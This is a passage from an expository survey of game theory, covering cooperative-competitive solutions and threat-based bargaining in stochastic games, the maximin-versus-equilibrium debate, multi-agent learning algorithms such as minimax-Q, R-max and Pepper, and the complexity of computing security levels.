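The floors are still a reasonable starting point because each player's floor depends only on that player's own payoffs, and the player can secure it alone without committing to anything in advance. But threats still affect a split that starts from the floors. Without Down, player 2's floor would be 5 and there would be nothing to bargain over. When Down is available at no extra cost, player 1 gains 2.5 if the split starts from the floors and only 2 under Nash's solution.

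### Two players in a stochastic game

In a two-player stochastic game, s and d depend on the state. To find s(z), we treat the players as a single decision-maker who maximises their total payoff from state z. To find d(z), we solve Shapley's equation with u₁ − u₂ as the payoff. The shares in state z are then (s(z) + d(z))/2 and (s(z) − d(z))/2. The proof that each share is at least the floor uses only expected totals, so it works in every state.

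The players could also strike a new bargain at every step, adding the next step's discounted shares to the current payoffs and applying the one-shot formula to the resulting table. This gives the same answer, because the sum of the two shares satisfies the single decision-maker's equation for s and their difference satisfies Shapley's equation for d.

In *Coco-Q*, Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) used this to define coco values for stochastic games and to learn them from play. Their algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, which estimates what each action is worth in each state and updates the estimate after every step. They proved that the algorithm converges and compared its strategies with those of other multi-player Q-learning algorithms on a set of examples. It helps that a table has only one coco value, even though it can have several equilibria.

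The fishery with the fence shows how the shares depend on the state. In High, the fishers have identical positions, so d = 0. Together they can produce 6 per step, so each gets 3. Once one of them has fenced off the best waters, s is 4 and d is 3 in favour of the grabber. The shares are then 3.5 and 0.5, the same as the fishers would get without talking.

### Coalitions against everyone else

With three or more players, the difference between two payoffs no longer describes the whole contest. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) explains that zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple minimax value, and therefore treats only two. Harsanyi had avoided this problem in 1963 by having every possible coalition play against all the remaining players.

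For a coalition S, let d_S be the value of the two-player zero-sum game in which S acts as one player, the rest act as the other, and the payoff is the total of S minus the total of the rest. For the coalition of all n players, d_S is simply s. Kohlberg and Neyman give each player i the share

(dᵢ,₁ + dᵢ,₂ + … + dᵢ,ₙ)/n,

where dᵢ,ₖ is the average of d_S over all coalitions of k players that include i. With two players this is Nash's formula. With three, player 1 gets

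s/3 + (d₁ − (d₂ + d₃)/2)/3,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the values for each player alone against the other two.

In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin (2023) give an example in which a tall player can reach two bananas alone, or four by climbing on a short player who agrees to help. With one short player, the tall player's share is 3 and the short player's is 1. With two short players, the tall player alone can guarantee a difference of 2 between its bananas and theirs, so d₁ = 2. Each short player alone faces opponents who can get all four bananas, so d₂ = d₃ = −4. The tall player's share is then 4/3 + (2 + 4)/3 = 10/3, and each short player gets 1/3. Competition between the two short players leaves them with a combined share of 2/3, less than the 1 that a single short player gets, although every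 player's floor is unchanged.

The loss from carrying out a threat also matters in larger games. Suppose an official makes a single decision to approve or block the projects of a large number of people. Each project is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the official. Kohlberg and Neyman find that the official's share approaches a quarter of the total. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% between them, but only about 8% if either one's approval is enough.

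In Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an official who blocks also risks punishment. If the expected loss from punishment is a fraction c of the damage, a single official's share falls to (1 − c)²/4 of the total, or one sixteenth when c = 1/2.

Shapley's own value, from 1953, starts instead from what each coalition can guarantee itself. Players join in random order, and each gets the average amount by which they raise what the group can guarantee. On average, half the owners join before the official, and their projects are worth nothing until the official joins. The official therefore gets half the total, whatever it costs to block the projects.

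### Existence in every finite stochastic game

Every contest between a coalition and the remaining players is a two-player zero-sum game. Kohlberg and Neyman used this to show that every finite stochastic game with transferable payoffs has exactly one such solution, with or without discounting. Without discounting, Mertens and Neyman's theorem guarantees that each contest has a value, so the solution exists whether or not the game has an approximate equilibrium.

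It also avoids the NP-hard problem of punishers who must randomise independently, because the members of each coalition coordinate their moves. However, the number of contests to solve grows exponentially with the number of players. Solving the contest for a coalition S also solves the one for its complement, so n players require 2ⁿ⁻¹ solutions, which is four for three players and 512 for ten.

The solution still gives every player at least the floor. For player 1, the floor is v₁, the payoff player 1 can guarantee against opponents who can coordinate. Suppose the other players are split into groups A and B, and player 1 joins A against B in one contest and B against A in another. If player 1 uses a maximin strategy in both, player 1 contributes at least v₁ to each coalition's value. The remaining contest between A and B counts with opposite signs in the two cases, so it cancels when the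 two coalition values are added, and their sum is at least 2v₁. Averaging over all ways of splitting the other players therefore gives player 1 a share of at least v₁.

### Paying a spoiler to wait

Kuhnle and colleagues tested these shares on grid games like the five that Munoz de Cote and Littman used, but with three or four players and side payments. In one game, three strong players start one step from a shared goal worth 100 and three steps from private goals worth 1,000 each. A weak player, D, starts two steps from the shared goal.

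D's floor is about 0, because the others can take the shared goal before D gets there. But once they set off for their private goals, D can end the game by taking the shared goal. In the solution, D first pays each of the others 116.3 to leave the shared goal alone, and each of them then pays D 332.8 to wait. D ends up with 747.2, and each of the others with 780.6.

Kuhnle and colleagues also computed the outcome if the players strike a new bargain in every state. The total is the same as before, but it is divided very differently. D gets only 385.8 and the others get 901.0 each, because D has little power in the first state.

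The two methods agree for two players because the difference between tomorrow's shares equals the value of tomorrow's contest. With more players, that equality no longer holds. In the banana game with two short players, the tall player's share exceeds the other two players' combined share by 8/3, while the value of that contest is 2. Kuhnle and colleagues proved that solving each coalition's contest over the whole game always gives a well-defined answer. Bargaining again in every state also produced an answer in all their tests, but they have not proved that it always does.

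Both methods gave the same values in a four-player version of the prisoner's dilemma grid. In that game, an algorithm that picks a correlated equilibrium in each state made all four players race for the central goal. Each player won a quarter of the time and had an expected value of 24, much less than with side payments. The algorithm failed to converge in most of the other games.

### The axiom that separates threats from floors

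Harsanyi's procedure for several players was complicated, and economists rarely used it. Myerson (1978), in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, had every set of players choose a joint threat and derived a division from two axioms. Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper gives the simpler formula above and shows that it is the only one that satisfies five axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the largest possible total.
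- **Symmetry:** two players with the same payoffs and interchangeable strategies get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player whose payoff is always 0 and whose actions affect nobody gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if the players play two unrelated games at once, their shares add up.
- **Balanced threats:** if d_S = 0 for every coalition, including the coalition of everyone, all players get 0.

The proof relies on the fact that a coalition's d_S is always the negative of its complement's. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) had already shown that, for any set of numbers with this property, exactly one way of dividing payoffs satisfies versions of Shapley's axioms.

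The five axioms imply respect for the floor, but this is not a reason to prefer threats to security levels. Kohlberg and Neyman show that Shapley's 1953 approach, which starts from guarantees, respects the floor too. It satisfies the same axioms except balanced threats, which it replaces with the condition that everyone gets 0 if every coalition can guarantee itself exactly as much as its complement can. The dispute is therefore about whether to measure a coalition's strength by how far ahead of its complement it can finish in a single contest, or by comparing the two sides' guarantees, which may require different strategies.

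### Threats without commitment

Nash's players commit to their threats before they talk. In the game with Up and Down, without commitment, player 1 would play Up if talks failed, since Up gives a higher payoff whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would then choose Left and get 5. Talks would start at (1, 5), which already has the largest total payoff, so player 1 would get no side payment. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that Down is not credible in purely competitive play but argue that the players can't ignore it in a cooperative process. Their argument holds only if something makes player 2 believe that player 1 might play Down.

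*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) strengthens the case for Nash's solution by developing his suggestion about which equilibrium to select. It then applies similar reasoning to two-player repeated games in which the players can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-shot setting. The analysis extends to stochastic games with contracts.

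The agreement itself also needs enforcing. In the fishery with the fence, the cooperative solution gives each fisher 3 per step, but without a binding contract every equilibrium gives each of them only 1. *Stability and cooperative solution in stochastic games* examines when players can do without contracts. Its method is to spread each player's total share σᵢ over time, so that in state z player i receives

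σᵢ(z) − δ Σ P(z′ | z, a) σᵢ(z′),

where a is the agreed joint action. From every state onwards, these payments are worth exactly the share that the solution would assign there, so nobody wants to renegotiate midway. The agreement is then a Nash equilibrium if the shares satisfy the deviation condition for stochastic games. In the fishery with the fence, no division of the total does.

### When players can't pay each other

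The formula with s and d also assumes that payoffs are transferable and that the players care only about expected amounts. Kalai and Kalai list both as limits on its use. If one player's payoffs aren't in the same currency as the other's, adding or subtracting them is meaningless.

Kohlberg and Neyman handle this case with a method from Shapley. They multiply each player's payoffs by a weight, which serves as an exchange rate, and solve the game as if players could transfer the weighted payoffs. If the players can reach the resulting shares without transferring anything, those shares are a solution.

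In Harsanyi's game, weights of 3 for the row player and 2 for the column player work. The largest weighted total is 11, which both Top with Left and Bottom with Left reach. The weighted differences, 7 and −4 in the top row and −5 and 6 in the bottom row, form a zero-sum game with value 1. The weighted shares must add up to 11 and differ by 1, so they are 6 and 5. Dividing by the weights gives payoffs of 2 and 2.5, which the players can get without transfers through the same coin-toss agreement that Friedman's threat sustains. Nash's 1950 solution, which starts from the floors, gives 2.05 and 2.425, so the threats change the payoffs only slightly in this game.

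Every finite stochastic game has a solution of this kind, with or without discounting. The solution is unique for two players, but games with more players may have several, and the theory provides no way to choose among them. According to Kuhnle and colleagues, earlier arbitration schemes for two players without transferable payoffs, such as the one in Kalai and Rosenthal's *Arbitration of Two-Party Disputes Under Ignorance* (1978), rely on Nash equilibria, which makes them hard to compute.

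### Evidence from human bargainers

For transferable payoffs, the theory predicts that if a player's payoff after failed talks rises by 1, that player's share will rise by 0.5 and the other's will fall by 0.5. Kalai and Kalai suggested in 2011 testing their theory on people bargaining face to face.

*The Bargaining Problem Revisited* draws on several two-person bargaining experiments to argue that people sometimes form their strategies around a minimum utility point and then reach agreements that differ from Nash's solution. This suggests that a personal minimum can affect which deal people reach, as well as rule out the worst offers. But the paper doesn't measure how far a deal moves when the payoffs after failed talks change, and the minimum people choose may not equal their security level.

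## Playing for the guarantee: the maximin debate and learning algorithms, 1966 to 2026

In the folk theorems and in bargaining, players treat their guarantees as a fallback while they aim for something better. But a player could instead use the maximin strategy and accept whatever payoff results. Game theorists have argued since 1966 about whether that makes sense in a general-sum game. The question became practical once programs began to learn games by playing them, because a program that doesn't yet know the game or the opponent may have nothing better to aim for.

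### Equal payoffs, different risks

A game of the kind that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) shows why maximin is attractive:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin and each expects 3. Each can also guarantee an expected 3. The row player does so by playing Top with probability 3/4, which yields an expected 3 against either column, and the column player by playing Left with probability 1/4. The equilibrium strategies guarantee each player only 2. For example, a row player who tosses a fair coin expects 4 if the column player chooses Left but 2 if she chooses Right.

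Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable, because playing the equilibrium earns nothing beyond the guarantee. His 1964 game, where the floors are 1.5 and 1.6, is another example. In 1966 he argued that rational players should use their maximin strategies in such games. According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) put it more strongly: "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Aumann and Maschler's 1972 paper also gives examples that cast doubt on minimax play in zero-sum games with several moves, so it was not a general defence of maximin.

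The usual objection is that maximin players would want to deviate. If the row player expects the column player to play Left a quarter of the time, Top gives him an average of 3.5 and Bottom 1.5, so he should always play Top. If the column player expects him to play Top three quarters of the time, Left gives her an average of 4.5 and Right 2.5, so she should always play Left. If both do this, he gets 2, less than he could have guaranteed.

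The equilibrium is the only pair of strategies that both players can expect without wanting to change their own. But it gives neither player a reason to toss the coin, because every strategy, including maximin, averages 3 against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. If the column player plays maximin, a row player who tosses the coin averages only 2.5.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Ismail makes a different objection. He takes a similar game, in which equilibrium and maximin both give the players 3 and 4, and adds one action for each player. A player who uses it always gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't also use it gets slightly less than 0. Nobody who expects 3 or 4 would choose this action, and the old equilibrium remains. But the new action is the only maximin strategy, and it guarantees only 0. A maximin player therefore gives up 3 or 4 to avoid a small loss that the opponent has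 no reason to cause.

The floor under an agreement also drops to 0 in this game, because each player can now hold the other to 0.

To fix this, Ismail judges each pair of strategies by the lowest payoff each player could get if the other either keeps to the pair or deviates profitably. By that measure the old maximin pair is still worth 3 and 4, since neither player gains by switching to the new action.

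How risky an equilibrium strategy looks can also depend on payments that the player can't influence. Suppose the row player in the game above receives an extra 1 when the column player chooses Left and loses 1 when she chooses Right. His choice doesn't affect these payments, so his best replies stay the same and his equilibrium payoff is still 3. But Top alone now guarantees 3, while the fair coin guarantees only 1. If we reverse the payments, the fair coin guarantees 3 and becomes his maximin strategy.

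Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that payments of this kind can do the same in any two-player game. For any chosen equilibrium, the payments can leave its payoffs unchanged and make every maximin strategy, including a pure one, guarantee those payoffs.

### What people choose

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and the tension between them persisted throughout the experiment. Which of the two predicted choices better depended on that risk. The results support the doubts about equilibrium, but they don't support Harsanyi's recommendation of maximin as a description of behaviour.

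In that experiment, both the subjects and their opponents could change their behaviour. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) held the opponent fixed by having people play against a computer that used its equilibrium mix. In an unprofitable game, only a minority of subjects played in line with the equilibrium strategy, and a larger share fitted the minimax strategy, the paper's name for maximin. These maximin players gave up nothing on average, because no strategy can earn more than the equilibrium payoff against an equilibrium opponent, and maximin guarantees that payoff in an unprofitable game. The experiment therefore shows what people prefer when safety doesn't lower their expected payoff, but it doesn't measure how much expected payoff they would give up for safety.

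Theoretical studies of learning don't settle the choice between equilibrium and maximin play either. In *Learning in unprofitable games* (2025), Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer studied several evolutionary and learning processes in a class of unprofitable games with three actions per player. The pure equilibrium and the pure maximin strategy were both unstable. Depending on the game, play could move towards a mixed equilibrium, away from it or in circles around it.

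### When two maximin players beat every equilibrium

In unprofitable games, maximin can at best match the equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked when two maximin players do strictly better than in any equilibrium. Their symmetric game with three actions, where the only equilibrium gives each player 5.75 and two maximin players get 6.125 each, has these payoffs, which Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, posted to a discussion group:

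| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

A maximin player never plays x, and plays y five times out of eight and z the rest. When both players play y, they get 8 each. Two maximin players do this in 39% of rounds. In equilibrium, each player plays x half the time and y only a quarter of the time, so they both play y in about 6% of rounds.

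Maximin also does well in a mixed population. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player gets 5.625. If players meet at random, the average maximin player earns more than the average equilibrium player by half the share of maximin players in the population, or 0.25 when they make up half of it. A few maximin players can spread through a population of equilibrium players, but not the other way round. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this against the argument, which they trace to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates anyone who doesn't maximise.

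That comparison assumes that players can't change their strategy. A player who knew the opponent was using maximin would play y and get 7.625, while the maximin player would get 6.5. In another of their games, two maximin players get 6 each. If one switches to the best reply, that player gets 7 and the one still using maximin gets 8. Switching still raises the switcher's own payoff, so mutual maximin is not stable there either.

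Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that mutual maximin can't be strictly better for both players than every equilibrium when each player has only two actions, because some equilibrium then gives at least one player as much as mutual maximin does. If one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, there are games where it is strictly better for both than every equilibrium, and it stays better after small changes to the payoffs. Such games aren't necessarily common. Across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked outcomes, neither rule does better on balance.

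Players need only their own payoffs to compute a maximin strategy, but a program in an unfamiliar game starts without even that information.

### Learning the guarantee from play

Michael Littman introduced an early algorithm for this problem, minimax-Q, in 1994. It keeps an estimate Q(z, a, b) of what the learner can expect after choosing a in state z while the opponent chooses b. Suppose the learner then receives u and play moves to z′. The update is

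Q(z, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(z, a, b) + α [u + δV(z′)],

where α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one observation moves the estimate, and V(z′) is the value of the zero-sum game whose entries are the current estimates for z′. In each state, as Crandall (2012), in *Just Add Pepper*, describes it, the algorithm plays the maximin strategy of the estimated table.

This is Shapley's equation with observations in place of known payoffs and probabilities. In the earlier game, Top and Left give a payoff of 2 and play continues, Bottom and Right give 1 and end the game, the other two cells give 0 and end it, and δ = 1/2. Suppose the learner has correct estimates for the last three cells but estimates Top and Left at 2, which leaves out the value of continuing. The maximin value of its table is then 2/3. The next time Top and Left are played, the learner adds half of that value to the payoff, which gives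 2 + 1/3. With α = 0.1, the estimate for Top and Left rises to about 2.033 and the table's maximin value to about 0.670. Further visits move the maximin value towards the true level, 0.7016.

The estimates converge to the security levels if the players keep playing every pair of actions in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. But the opponent chooses one action in each pair, and *A near-optimal polynomial time algorithm for learning* (2000) points out that an adversary can withhold information by rarely or never using some actions. The paper's solution covers games in which only one player's actions affect the next state.

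R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed for zero-sum games more generally, addresses this with optimistic initial estimates. The learner assumes that every pair of actions yields the highest possible payoff until it has tried that pair K times, then uses the payoffs it has observed. Throughout, it plays the maximin strategy for the game defined by its current estimates.

Suppose Top gives the learner 3 against Left and 0 against Right, Bottom gives it 1 and 2, and the learner initially knows only that no payoff exceeds 3. If the opponent always plays Left, the learner discovers the 3 and the 1, plays Top and gets 3 every time, without needing to know its payoffs against Right. If the opponent switches to Right, the learner discovers the 0, and the value of its table falls from 3 to 1.8. Once it also discovers the 2, the value falls to 1.5, the true security level.

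The value of the learner's current table is never much below the true value. At every stage, the learner can expect roughly the table's value unless play reaches a pair it hasn't tried enough, which can happen only a limited number of times. With ten states and three actions per player, there are 90 pairs, so K = 100 allows at most 9,000 such steps. If an opponent avoids an action to hide it from the learner, the opponent can't use that action to hurt the learner.

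### Safety as a requirement

Minimax-Q is designed only to secure the guarantee. In 2004 Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed treating the guarantee as a minimum standard for learning algorithms designed to earn more. Against any opponent, a learner's average payoff should be no more than a small ε below its security level. The learner should also play nearly a best reply to opponents from a chosen class, and do well against copies of itself.

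In a repeated one-shot game, a learner can meet the first requirement by limiting its total losses. M-Qubed, an algorithm that Crandall builds on, learns which actions yield the highest payoffs given the last few rounds, but switches to maximin once its total losses pass a threshold. If a learner that knows its security level switches to maximin after falling a total of 100 points behind it, its expected average payoff over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.01 below that level. Before reaching the limit, the learner can risk losses to try cooperating. Crandall reports that M-Qubed learns to play the Nash bargaining solution against itself in many repeated one-shot games, and that its long-run payoff doesn't fall below its maximin value.

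A budget doesn't work when one mistake can lower the floor permanently. Suppose a learner in the fishery with the fence doesn't know which of its two actions is restraint, and the other fisher always grabs. If the learner also grabs in High, it can get 1 per step from then on, which is its security level. If it restrains once, the other fisher fences off the best waters and leaves it with 0.5 per step forever. The first move is a guess, so for at least one labelling of the actions, the learner restrains with probability at least 1/2 and averages at most 0.75 in the long run. No learning algorithm can therefore meet Powers and Shoham's requirement in this fishery. As with FolkEgal, restarting the game after each episode removes the problem.

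### Pepper

Crandall's Pepper algorithm uses such restarts to extend methods for repeated one-shot games to stochastic games. The learner sees its own payoffs and the other player's actions, but not the other player's payoffs, and it has to learn how the state changes. Pepper runs a separate copy of a method such as M-Qubed in every state. Each copy uses a payoff table in which each entry combines the current payoff with the estimated value V(z′) of the next state.

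Minimax-Q takes V(z) to be what the learner could guarantee from state z. Pepper uses a mixture:

V(z) = λ · (optimistic estimate) + (1 − λ) · (average based on actual play).

The weight λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of visits, but resets to 1 whenever an entry in the state's table drops to a new low. Optimism keeps the learner from settling too early for a poor strategy, and the second term eventually bases the estimates on what the learner actually receives. If the other player cooperates, the value of reaching that state rises above the guarantee.

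To show why this was needed, Crandall compared existing methods in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can rush for a contested gate or use another one. If both rush, each gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 5. A player who rushes alone gets 7 and the other gets 1. Rushing guarantees 2. These are average payoffs per episode against five opponents:

| Method | Itself | Always rushes | Never rushes | Random | Tit for tat |
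|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Minimax | 2.0 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| FolkEgal | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |

The first two rows come from runs of 200,000 episodes, and Crandall derived the other two from descriptions of the algorithms. The minimax learner stays close to its guarantee of 2 against an opponent who always rushes and takes full advantage of one who never does. But it gets only 2 against itself and against tit for tat, which copies what the other player did last, although 5 is available in both cases. Q-learning and the correlated-equilibrium method both fall below the floor against the opponent who always rushes. FolkEgal never falls below the floor, but it has to know the other player's payoffs and how the state changes.

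Crandall found that some of the algorithms he built with Pepper outperformed existing ones in a test game.

### Regret against the security level

A learner that eventually reaches its guarantee may still lose a lot on the way. Regret measures this loss. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the gap between what an optimal policy would have earned and what the learner actually earned. With an opponent in the game, the optimal policy depends on what the opponent does, so we need to choose a benchmark. If the security level is v and the learner earns u₁, u₂ and so on in T episodes, its regret against the security level is

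T · v − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T).

If this grows more slowly than T, the average payoff per episode approaches v or exceeds it.

A more ambitious benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, given how the opponent actually played. In stochastic games with unknown transitions, it is out of reach in any reasonable time. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, cite lower bounds from 2021 and 2022 which show that, with H steps per episode, regret can be as large as a constant times

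min(√(2ᴴT), T).

For H = 20, the bound grows in proportion to T for about the first million episodes, so the average loss per episode need not shrink during that time. It holds even if the opponent's policies depend only on the current state.

The security level is a much easier target. In 2021 Yi Tian and colleagues, who had proved one of those lower bounds, gave an algorithm whose regret against the security level over T episodes grows at most like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even if the learner never sees the opponent's actions. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks about tenfold when the number of episodes grows a thousandfold. The result also holds for a player in a general-sum game.

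Ablin and Cohen instead study a learner that sees the states and the opponent's actions but not the payoffs, and doesn't know how the state changes. The opponent may know everything. Learning with so little information would be hopeless in general, but their games are zero-sum and symmetric in every state, which means that swapping the two players' actions reverses the payoff. The value is then 0, and the learner can reach it by imitation. If rock against paper comes up as often as paper against rock, the gains and losses cancel, whatever they are. The learner therefore chooses its actions to keep such counts balanced in each state.

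With n actions, S states and episodes of H steps, the expected total payoff after T episodes differs from 0 by at most a constant times

n√(TSH),

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For three actions, ten states and five steps, the formula gives about 0.21 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.021 after a million, ignoring the constant. The bound applies in both directions, so imitation forces a draw against a weak opponent too.

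Ablin and Cohen also consider games in which swapping the players' policies reverses the expected total payoff, but individual states need not be symmetric. They prove that moving payoffs between steps makes any such game symmetric in every state without changing the expected total for any pair of policies, so this class is not really broader.

### Caution between partners

These guarantees assume that the other player may be hostile. If the other player is a partner, preparing for the worst can make cooperation harder. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Stag Hunt, where two players each hunt stag or hare. Suppose a hare is worth 3 whatever the other player does, and a stag is worth 4 to each player if both hunt it but 0 to a player who hunts it alone. Maximin players hunt hares and get 6 in total instead of 8.

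A player who cares only about the average payoff hunts stag if the partner does so at least 75% of the time. If the player is a little more cautious and subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the average, this threshold rises to about 83%, because the payoff from stag varies and the payoff from hare does not. Ganguly and colleagues show that any such caution about payoffs raises the threshold. When partners are still learning and sometimes experiment, a higher threshold makes cooperation more likely to break down.

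They propose being cautious about learning instead. Their algorithm makes smaller updates when the partner is unpredictable, multiplying each by

1/(1 + βp(1 − p)),

where p is the estimated probability that the partner cooperates and β sets the degree of caution. With β = 4, an even chance of cooperation halves the update. They report that this kept cooperation near 100% in repeated Stag Hunts with severe partner noise, where standard learners stopped cooperating, but that it failed when partners changed their behaviour too drastically.

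Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, find that caution about a partner can also help. Each player in their model prepares for an imaginary adversary who changes the partner's behaviour to do as much damage as possible. The adversary is penalised for moving far from what the partner really does, and this penalty shrinks as a parameter τ grows. At τ = 0 the players take no precautions against the partner, and as τ grows without limit they approach maximin play, provided they don't randomise for its own sake.

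In one example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Both lose half the square of the distance by which they miss, and each also loses half the square of its own effort. With a fixed amount of randomness in their behaviour, each pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − τ/2). Leaving out a constant loss from the randomness, their payoffs are:

| Caution τ | Average force of each robot | Payoff of each robot |
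|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.100 |
| close to 2 | 0.500 | −0.125 |

Without caution, each robot does too little because it relies on the other. Some caution makes both push harder and leaves both better off, but when τ exceeds about 1.7, they are worse off than with no caution.

Caution has opposite effects in the two games because a hunter's effort is wasted if the other hunter gives up on the stag, whereas a robot has more reason to push if its partner stops pushing.

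Qu and colleagues also prove that enough caution removes free-riding, measured as the difference in effort between two partners. In their experiments on several cooperative tasks, a standard learning method repeatedly produced free-riders, and their cautious version worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners. The theorem doesn't guarantee that cautious partners will cooperate, though, since two hunters who both chase hares aren't free-riding either.

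## How hard the security level is to compute, 1966 to November 2026

A player who already knows every state, payoff and probability still has to compute the security level, and the time this takes depends mostly on δ. When δ is well below 1, methods from the 1950s and 1960s are fast. When 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with the length of the game's description, those methods can take exponential time. For example, a description can set 1 − δ to 10⁻⁵⁰ with about fifty digits, and value iteration would then need more than 10⁵⁰ steps. For over thirty years nobody knew whether exponential time was avoidable, until algorithms from October and November 2026 avoided it.

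### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Hoffman and Karp introduced for stochastic games in 1966, improves a strategy directly, whereas value iteration updates guesses about the levels and derives a strategy only at the end. Given a guess for each state, the player solves each state's matrix and combines the maximin strategies into one stationary strategy. The player then computes what this strategy guarantees if used forever. A linear program can do this, because fixing the player's strategy leaves the opponent with a one-player problem. The resulting guarantees become the next guesses.

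Once the old strategy guarantees the guessed values, a round of policy iteration does at least as well as a step of value iteration. Shapley's operation T can't lower these guesses, because the old strategy still achieves them. Playing the new strategy for one step and then the old one guarantees at least the updated guesses, and playing the new one at every step guarantees at least as much. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most δ, and often by much less.

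Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper version in 1969. They fix both players' strategies from the current matrices and compute what that pair of strategies is worth, which only requires solving linear equations. This is Newton's method applied to Shapley's equation. It is usually fast, but it can cycle, as this game with δ = 3/4 shows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, play continues | 6, play ends |
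| Bottom | 0, play continues | 0, play continues |

The row player's level is 6. Always playing Top guarantees it, because the opponent can end the game at 6 or pay 3 at every step, which is worth 12. Starting from a guess of 0, the three methods produce these guesses:

| Method | Successive guesses |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3, 5.25, 6 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 6 |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 12, 0, 12, 0, … |

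With a guess of 0, the matrix game's solution is Top and Left, a pair worth 12 if repeated forever, so the next guess is 12. The top row then becomes 12 and 6, and both entries in the bottom row become 9. The row player switches to Bottom, which is worth 0 if repeated forever, so the guess returns to 0.

In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski added a safeguard. Their method measures how far T would still move the guess for each state, sums the squares of these distances, and shortens the Newton step until the sum falls. In this example, half of the first step leads from 0 to 6, which is the answer.

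A counterexample from 2025 showed that this method can also loop forever. A game with a single decision is enough to see how. In state 1, the player receives 1 and chooses whether to stop or go on to state 2, which pays 1 at every step. With δ = 3/4, both states are worth 4. If both guesses are 0, stopping and going on look equally good. Suppose the method picks stopping. That strategy is worth 1 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, so the method tries to move the guesses a fraction α of the way to (1, 4). At the new guesses (α, 4α), T would move the first by 1 + 2α and the second by 1 − α, and the sum of squares is

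(1 + 2α)² + (1 − α)² = 2 + 2α + 5α².

It was 2 at the start, so every step makes it larger, however short. The method keeps shortening the step and never moves.

Falling back on value iteration fixes this. Applying T shrinks the largest distance to at most δ times its previous size, so a program can take a Newton step when it does at least as well and apply T otherwise. In the example, one application of T raises both guesses to 1. Continuing then looks better than stopping, and the next Newton step gives exactly 4 in both states.

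For a fixed δ, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that policy iteration needs only polynomially many arithmetic operations in turn-based games, however many digits the payoffs have. But their bound contains 1/(1 − δ), and Friedmann constructed games in which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds when δ is part of the input. The difficulty of such games seems to depend on their exact payoffs. Loff and Skomra, and independently Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, showed that small random changes to the payoffs make turn-based games without chance moves solvable in polynomial time on average.

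### Simple stochastic games

Anne Condon isolated the difficulty in 1992 with simple stochastic games. In such a game, a token moves along the arrows of a graph. Player 1 chooses the next arrow at some vertices, player 2 chooses at others, and a fair coin flip determines it at the rest. Player 1 wins if the token reaches a target, and player 2 wins otherwise. Player 1's security level is the highest probability of winning that player 1 can guarantee.

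These games have no δ, but a discounted game can approximate them if δ is close enough to 1. Suppose the token must pass 30 coin vertices in a row to reach the target, and every tail sends it back to the start. The token reaches the target with probability 1, but takes about 2.1 billion tosses on average. If 1 − δ is one millionth, player 1's level in the discounted game is about 0.0005 instead of 1. Each further coin vertex doubles the average number of tosses, so 1 − δ has to shrink exponentially with the size of the graph.

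Since the players never move simultaneously, neither has to randomise, and each can play optimally by choosing one arrow in advance at each of their vertices. A player with 100 vertices and two arrows at each has about 10³⁰ such strategies, too many to try. But any single strategy is easy to check, because a linear program finds the opponent's best reply. A strategy for player 1 is therefore enough to show that player 1 can win with probability at least 1/2, and if player 1 can't, a strategy for player 2 is enough to show that.

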